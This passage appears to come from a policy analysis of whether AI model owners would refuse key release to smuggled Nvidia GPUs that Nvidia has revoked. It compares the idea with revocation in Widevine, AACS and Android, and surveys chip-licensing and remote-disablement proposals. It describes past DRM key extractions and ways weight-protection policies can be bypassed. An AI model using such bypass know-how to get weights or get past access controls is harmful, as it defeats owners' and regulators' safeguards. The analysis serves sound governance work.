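If the holders instead mix their work, so that every GPU spends 5% of its time on work that needs a key, all 1,000 will eventually reach the checkpoint. Revoking all of them would still stop only 5% of the total work, but Nvidia would have had a chance to see every chip.

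These figures also overstate the loss, because the holder of a refused GPU can switch to an open-weight model the same day and lose only the difference in value between that model and the closed one.

The reported uses of diverted chips suggest that 5% of them, or perhaps fewer, would ever request a key. For the share to reach 30%, many more developers would have to put closed weights on customers' hardware, and the holders of diverted chips would have to be among those customers. If 5% of Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips requested a key, that would be about 23,000 GPUs, leaving 443,000 that never would.

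## Whether model owners would enforce revocation

Few diverted chips would request a model key. When one does, revocation keeps it from getting the key only if the key-release service refuses the request. There is no documented case of Nvidia revoking a GPU, so no model owner is known to have had to decide whether to refuse a revoked one. The available evidence comes from developers' statements about their weights and customers, and from older systems for films and phones in which one company revokes a device and another has to refuse it.

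### Why an owner would refuse

A model owner can refuse a machine without asking anyone, because Nvidia leaves it to the owner to define who may run the model.

Model owners have a motive to enforce revocation. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, estimates that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and warns that someone who obtained the weights could remove the model's safeguards and redistribute it. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* proposes giving GPUs unique cryptographic identities and keeping weights encrypted until a GPU loads them. Only authorised GPUs should be able to decrypt the weights, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*. In the security policy for its partnerships with governments, OpenAI promises that nobody will gain access without its direct approval,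 and says that some advanced models may be too risky for certain deployment environments.

These statements are about theft, so they give an owner a strong reason to refuse a GPU whose private key someone has extracted, but a weaker reason to refuse a smuggled GPU that still protects the weights.

Developers have other reasons to turn customers away, though. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership, which Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) describes as the first such limit by a US AI company. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reports that the change could affect revenues in the hundreds of millions. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that companies from restricted regions were still reaching its services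 through subsidiaries in other countries, and that their governments could compel them to share data or help intelligence agencies.

Many holders of smuggled chips would fall under this ban, so Anthropic would have its own reason to refuse them. It could refuse them by name, without checking a certificate. Revocation would help when a customer hid its ownership, because a smuggled GPU in a supposedly Malaysian company's server is a good reason to ask who controls the company.

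Refusing also takes less effort than making an exception, because Nvidia's SDK rejects revoked certificates by default.

### What a refusal costs

Each refusal costs almost nothing to process, but the owner may lose a customer. Suppose a licence for the eight-GPU server earns $1 million a year, and the owner would lose $300 million if the weights leaked. Refusing the server pays if serving it has more than a 1 in 300 chance of causing a leak. If the model were worth only $5 million, the chance would have to exceed 1 in 5.

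These figures are assumptions, and a leak could cost an owner more or less than it spent on training. But they suggest that the developers with the most valuable weights have the strongest reason to refuse a request from a diverted chip, and those developers rarely put their weights on customers' hardware. A company that sells a small, specialised model for use on customers' own servers is more likely to receive such a request, and more tempted to grant it.

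### Enforcement in name only

An owner that keeps Nvidia's defaults carries out Nvidia's decision, usually without learning the reason. Whether this counts as enforcement by the owner depends on what would happen if the owner disagreed. If the owner never looks at the refusals, Nvidia is in effect the enforcer. An owner that investigates refusals, keeps its own admission list and asks Nvidia to justify doubtful revocations uses the revocation status Nvidia reports as one input to its own decision.

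Nvidia may also choose not to revoke diverted chips. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that kill switches create single points of failure, and rejects the comparison with remote wiping on phones because the phone's user controls that feature. Revoking a certificate is milder than a kill switch because the GPU keeps computing, but a customer that could no longer load its model might not care about the difference. China's main cybersecurity regulator has already summoned Nvidia to question it about its chips' verification functions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. Using certificates against smuggling would add to such suspicions and could reduce Nvidia's sales.

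Even after Nvidia revokes a chip, the model owner can relax its policy or switch to a verifier that never checks revocation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker who took over an owner's cloud administrator account could gain access to the weights with a simple policy edit. A sales manager who wanted to keep a large customer could request a similar edit through proper channels. The customer cannot edit the policy itself, so revocation still binds it until someone at the model owner makes an exception. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a model needs its key. This would make it harder to grant an exception unnoticed.

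The most serious objection is that diversion does not affect a chip's ability to protect secrets. An H100 with an intact key encrypts its traffic equally well in Shenzhen and Kuala Lumpur, so a model owner worried only about theft might see no reason to refuse it.

Model owners have a reason to enforce revocation, because a chip's diversion is evidence about the people around it. Somebody misled the seller or the authorities about where the server was going, and the cheap attacks on CPU memory need only physical access and a willingness to try. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that calls for protection against physical attacks when confidential computing guards the most dangerous models. Current CPUs don't provide that protection, so the model owner has to trust whoever holds the server. This reason is weaker when the holder is a hospital that bought its server from a dishonest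 reseller.

An owner in doubt should refuse the first key request. Revocation can cut off future keys but cannot recall weights already extracted, according to *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026), a survey of AI on devices outside data centres.

### Proposals for enforcement through hardware

Writers on hardware governance have mostly proposed controls that would stop the chip itself from working. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes new firmware that would make a GPU require a licence. An owner whose chips were offline would send the chips' identifiers to a regulator, which would check that the owner was allowed to have the chips and sign the licences with its private key. Ansari describes a version of this scheme in which a GPU falls to 1% of its performance when the licence expires. Chip makers might accept such a system if it let them sell to customers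 whom export controls would otherwise exclude.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that if a batch of chips were diverted, the authorities would switch off the signal that keeps them running, and that the prospect of this would discourage smuggling. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that licensing and remote attestation would make smuggled hardware less useful over time, but presents them as a supplement to export controls.

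In *Part II*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe a scheme that resembles a key-release service, in which a chip would receive its next licence only after auditors had evidence that its recent use followed the rules. Changes to those rules would need approval from a sufficient number of chosen stakeholders. They note that firmware changes would probably need substantial help from chip designers, whose designs are proprietary. They estimate that new chips with built-in controls would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in leading AI development.

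*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that remote authorisation could "digitize" export controls, basing them more on how people use chips and less on who has them. But it warns that remote enforcement has significant downsides, including security risks of its own, and may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues urge caution with verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many states would not accept one party having that power over their chips.

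Some technical problems are also unsolved. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) includes the question of how to attest all the chips in a cluster together, which would help show whether their users comply with export controls.

A key-release checkpoint avoids some of these difficulties. It works with chips that Nvidia already sells, and a GPU that is refused a key can still run anything else. It is also easier to defend politically, because a company has an ordinary commercial right to withhold its own product from a customer. But Baker and colleagues' concern about a single party also applies here, because if most model owners automatically followed the status Nvidia gives a chip, one decision by Nvidia could cut a server off from all of their models at once.

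### Who has proposed key release as a revocation point

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests encrypting a model's weights with the public keys of the chips that will run it, so that no other chip could decrypt them. Inspectors would then know where to look for every copy in use. According to the paper, this scheme probably wouldn't survive physical attacks unless manufacturers hardened the chips substantially.

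Revocation would have little effect if each chip already held the private key it needed, because the chip could still decrypt files it had received before the revocation. A key-release service can refuse a revoked chip later because it keeps the key and decides on each request separately.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which AI chips would encrypt the weights during training and the model would be unusable outside authorised environments until an oversight body granted a key. The oversight body would control the key, and the party it restrains may be the developer itself. The stated purposes are to slow deployment and require central approval. The paper also suggests that several parties might have to authorise a release jointly.

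*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) mentions, as future work, licences that would allow a chip to run only particular weights. OpenAI's plan for authorised GPUs would need some way to withdraw authorisation, but it addresses theft, not smuggling. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* links revocation to the loss of future keys. Its mechanism is perhaps the closest to the one discussed here, but the paper is about recovering compromised devices.

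None of these works proposes that a key-release service refuse a diverted GPU because Nvidia has revoked its certificate. Ansari's list of 20 hardware governance mechanisms includes attestation, licensing and remote disablement, but not this idea. Such a checkpoint would combine existing ideas in a way their authors have not endorsed.

### Widevine and the streaming services

Google's Widevine, a system that protects films on phones and in browsers, is the closest working parallel. A streaming service encrypts its films, and a licence server gives the decryption key to a device that proves its identity. Google revokes devices that have known security flaws and can no longer get updates. The streaming service, or the company that runs its licence server, is then supposed to refuse them keys.

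In *WideLeak*, Patat, Sabt and Fouque tested whether streaming services enforced revocation. They tried to play films on ten streaming apps using a Nexus 5, a 2013 phone that no longer received Android updates. Disney+, HBO Max and Starz refused to set up the phone, which led the researchers to conclude that Google had revoked it. The other seven apps played the film, although Amazon's used its own copy of Widevine. The researchers then extracted the phone's root key and recovered unprotected films from six of the seven, including Netflix. They concluded that many services cared more about reaching customers than about applying the revocation rules.

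This is strong evidence against assuming that model owners would refuse to release keys to revoked chips. The revocations concerned real security flaws, and the services' own films were at risk. A model owner whose weights are safe on a diverted chip would have less reason to refuse than Netflix did. However, model owners have more reason to enforce revocation in one respect, because releasing a key puts the full model at risk, whereas the services risked little by serving an old phone that could play only low-resolution video.

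Some of the leniency came from a default setting. PallyCon, a company that runs licence servers, told customers that it had been overriding Google's revocations to avoid a sudden loss of service. From 24 May 2022 it refused revoked Android devices unless a customer chose to serve them. DoveRunner's *ErrorCode 7110 7115 7116 Widevine device or browser revocation errors* (Patil) describes the later arrangement, in which a service can override some revocations by changing one setting but cannot issue a licence to a device that Google has permanently removed. Its example of a reason to override is the convenience of people with certain Android phones.

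Google has also revoked old versions of the Widevine software in desktop browsers. *DRM Announcements*, from Axinom, another licence provider, lists a deadline of 20 January 2026 for the most recent revocation. Most browsers update automatically, so their users notice nothing. But after an earlier deadline in October 2024, people on Windows 7 and 8 could not get the new version. Axinom told services that wanted to keep these users that they must override the revocation and accept the risk to their films.

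None of these notices gives the number of devices affected. Axinom reports that Google revokes individual devices daily and whole device series once a month, so licence servers can handle revocations as narrow as a single GPU. Axinom's cloud customers enforce these revocations just by using its service, which follows Google's list.

### AACS and the high-definition discs

The licensing authority for AACS, the encryption system for HD DVD and Blu-ray films, revoked a player's keys by changing the encryption on new discs so that the player could not decrypt them. Once a disc was on sale, no shop or film studio could choose to let a revoked player play it.

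In early 2007, hackers extracted a key from WinDVD, a program that plays films on computers. Its maker, Corel, issued a mandatory update on 6 April. Revoking the key affected every WinDVD user, whether or not they had copied a film, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hackers v Hollywood, Round 2* (2007). Anyone who put a new disc into a computer with the old version would also be unable to play high-definition films they already owned. The article doesn't give the number of users.

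According to Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), the first discs to carry the AACS revocation were due on 22 May, three months after the leaked key appeared online. *HD DVD, Blu-ray protection in question after attacks* gave an earlier date, reporting that discs issued after 23 April would not play in the old software. One cause of the delay was a contract that gave player makers 90 days' notice before a revocation.

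The revocation was also ineffective. On 17 May, five days before the discs' official release, the company SlySoft updated its copying program to unlock them. It had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret until the authority revoked the known ones. CDRinfo reported that users of the updated WinDVD soon had a workaround too.

The authority could revoke hardware players more precisely because each had its own keys. According to CDRinfo, an AACS spokesman told PC World that the authority could revoke one player without affecting any other. Nvidia's device certificates also make it possible to revoke devices individually.

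An issuer may also decide not to revoke. Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007) describes an attacker who keeps a stolen player key secret and uses it to release keys for a few films each week. If the authority revokes the stolen key, the attacker loses any reason to keep it secret and can publish it, which unlocks every older disc, so the authority may do better by tolerating the smaller leak.

Nvidia could have to choose between revoking a smuggled GPU and letting it keep sending attestation requests. Each request may help Nvidia or investigators trace the chip, and revoking the chip would warn the holder to stop sending them.

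Microsoft appears to have set a high threshold for revoking certificates in PlayReady, its film-protection system. *Microsoft PlayReady deficiencies / content key sniffing on Windows* (2024) criticizes Microsoft for having revoked none about a year and a half after researchers reported flaws affecting a Polish video service. Microsoft had told the researchers that it revokes certificates in response to large-scale real-world piracy or strong pressure.

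### Android's list of revoked keys

An Android app can request proof from the phone's secure hardware that the phone's software is intact. The proof depends on an attestation key, which Google can revoke. Barnes and Willden (2019) explain in *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* that Google found the standard revocation lists and OCSP too inflexible, so it published its own list of revoked and suspended keys. Each app's developer decides whether to check the list and what to do about a match.

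Google allows four reasons for an entry on its revocation list: a compromised key, a compromised certificate authority, a replaced key and a software flaw. All four concern whether the key or the phone is still reliable, so a stolen or smuggled phone would not qualify.

Manufacturers install the same attestation key in many phones so that apps cannot use the key to track one person. Android's compatibility rules suggest groups of 100,000 phones, so revoking one leaked key could make a similar number of honest owners fail the check. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* describes this as a trade-off for Google, because people can keep forging proofs with a leaked key while it remains valid.

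Honest owners could not fix the problem without the manufacturer's help, according to XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13*. People who had modified their phones could buy leaked keys to pass the check. A-SIT Plus cites community reports that Google often revokes traded keys within days or a couple of weeks, and warns that many sellers offer keys that no longer work.

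Google has since moved to short-lived certificates that phones fetch online, so phones can recover after a compromise. But a GPU's identity key is permanently stored in its fuses. A customer whose GPU Nvidia revoked by mistake would depend on Nvidia to lift a hold or issue a new certificate.

Google's guidance gives apps room to relax their checks for revoked keys, though there is no clear record of apps doing so after refusing people. An archived copy of *Key attestation* tells developers to check for revoked keys and not to fully trust the attestation if they find one. It adds that a phone with a revoked key is still at least as trustworthy as one that offers only software attestation. A game that accepts phones with only software attestation would therefore have little reason to refuse phones with revoked keys, while a bank might refuse both. A-SIT Plus recommends always checking Google's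 revocation list and notes that developers can add their own.

| | Widevine | AACS | Android | GPU key release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who revokes | Google | The AACS licensing authority | Google | Nvidia |
| Who refuses | Streaming service or its licence provider | The new disc | App developer | Model owner or its contractor |
| Smallest target | One device | One hardware player | Usually a batch of phones | One GPU |
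| Can the refusing party make exceptions? | Yes, unless the revocation is permanent | No | Yes | Yes |

Refusal was reliable only when the refusing party could not make exceptions, as with AACS discs and permanent Widevine revocations. Model owners can, so their enforcement would probably be uneven. Most would refuse a revoked GPU at first because their software does so by default. They might be tempted to make an exception if an important customer complained and Nvidia's reason for the revocation seemed to have nothing to do with the safety of the weights.

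Streaming services overrode revocations partly because each one threatened to cut off a whole group of paying viewers. Nvidia, by contrast, can revoke one GPU at a time, so a model owner that refuses one server has only one customer to deal with and can investigate the case.

### Conditions that would change the outcome

A separate "diverted" reason code would fit smuggled chips better than the standard revocation reasons do, but it could also weaken enforcement. Issuers can create their own reasons, as Google's list does with "software flaw". At present, any revoked GPU might have a stolen key, so a model owner that cares only about theft has to refuse them all. If Nvidia marked some GPUs as diverted, the owner would know that the keys in those GPUs were probably intact and might decide to serve them. Widevine created a similar opening by letting services override some revocations but not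 others. The code would help most with owners that already bar certain countries or companies. With other owners, it would do more harm than good unless they had another reason to refuse diverted chips.

Liability could give model owners a reason to enforce revocation. An owner that releases a key to a chip marked only "revoked" can say it suspected a technical fault, but if the status is "diverted", the owner knows the chip was probably smuggled. US export rules already prohibit servicing an item while knowing that it was exported illegally, though it is unclear whether releasing a model key counts as servicing a GPU. A regulator could settle this by publishing guidance. Owners would then have to weigh a possible penalty against the value of the customer, and the smaller companies that have the most to lose by refusing a customer might become stricter.

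A new law could require model owners to refuse revoked chips. The US Chip Security Act instead requires companies to verify that advanced chips remain in authorised locations, and it explicitly rules out kill switches, according to *The Chip Security Act* by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the measure. Location checks could give Nvidia better grounds for revoking a chip, but model owners would still decide how to respond.

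Contract terms are easier to change. The owner's contract could require customers to show where they bought their GPUs, and state that a revoked certificate suspends service without compensation. The owner could then refuse keys to a revoked chip without breaking its promise of reliable service. The contract should also say who may approve an exception and for how long. Notice periods are a risk, as the AACS agreement shows. If a customer negotiated 90 days' notice before losing access, a diverted chip could keep getting keys for three months after its revocation.

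Cloud providers and the companies that run key-release services would need matching terms. PallyCon tightened the rule for many streaming services at once by changing its default. A key-release company could do the same for its model owners by refusing revoked GPUs unless an owner objected in writing.

The last condition is a status source that doesn't depend on Nvidia. A regulator or an industry body could keep its own list of diverted GPUs, using the device identifiers that appear in attestation results. A release policy would then require both a "good" status from Nvidia and no entry on the second list, much as an Android app can combine Google's list with its own. This would cover chips that Nvidia was reluctant to revoke for commercial reasons, and the certificate would still serve its original purpose of showing whether the chip's key is sound.

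The list's operator would have the same trouble matching serial numbers to device identifiers as a model owner with its own list. It would also need an appeal process, because a wrong entry could cut an honest buyer off from several models at once. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve an enforcement action, which would suit such a list. For example, adding an entry could require agreement from the regulator and an independent reviewer who had seen the evidence of diversion.
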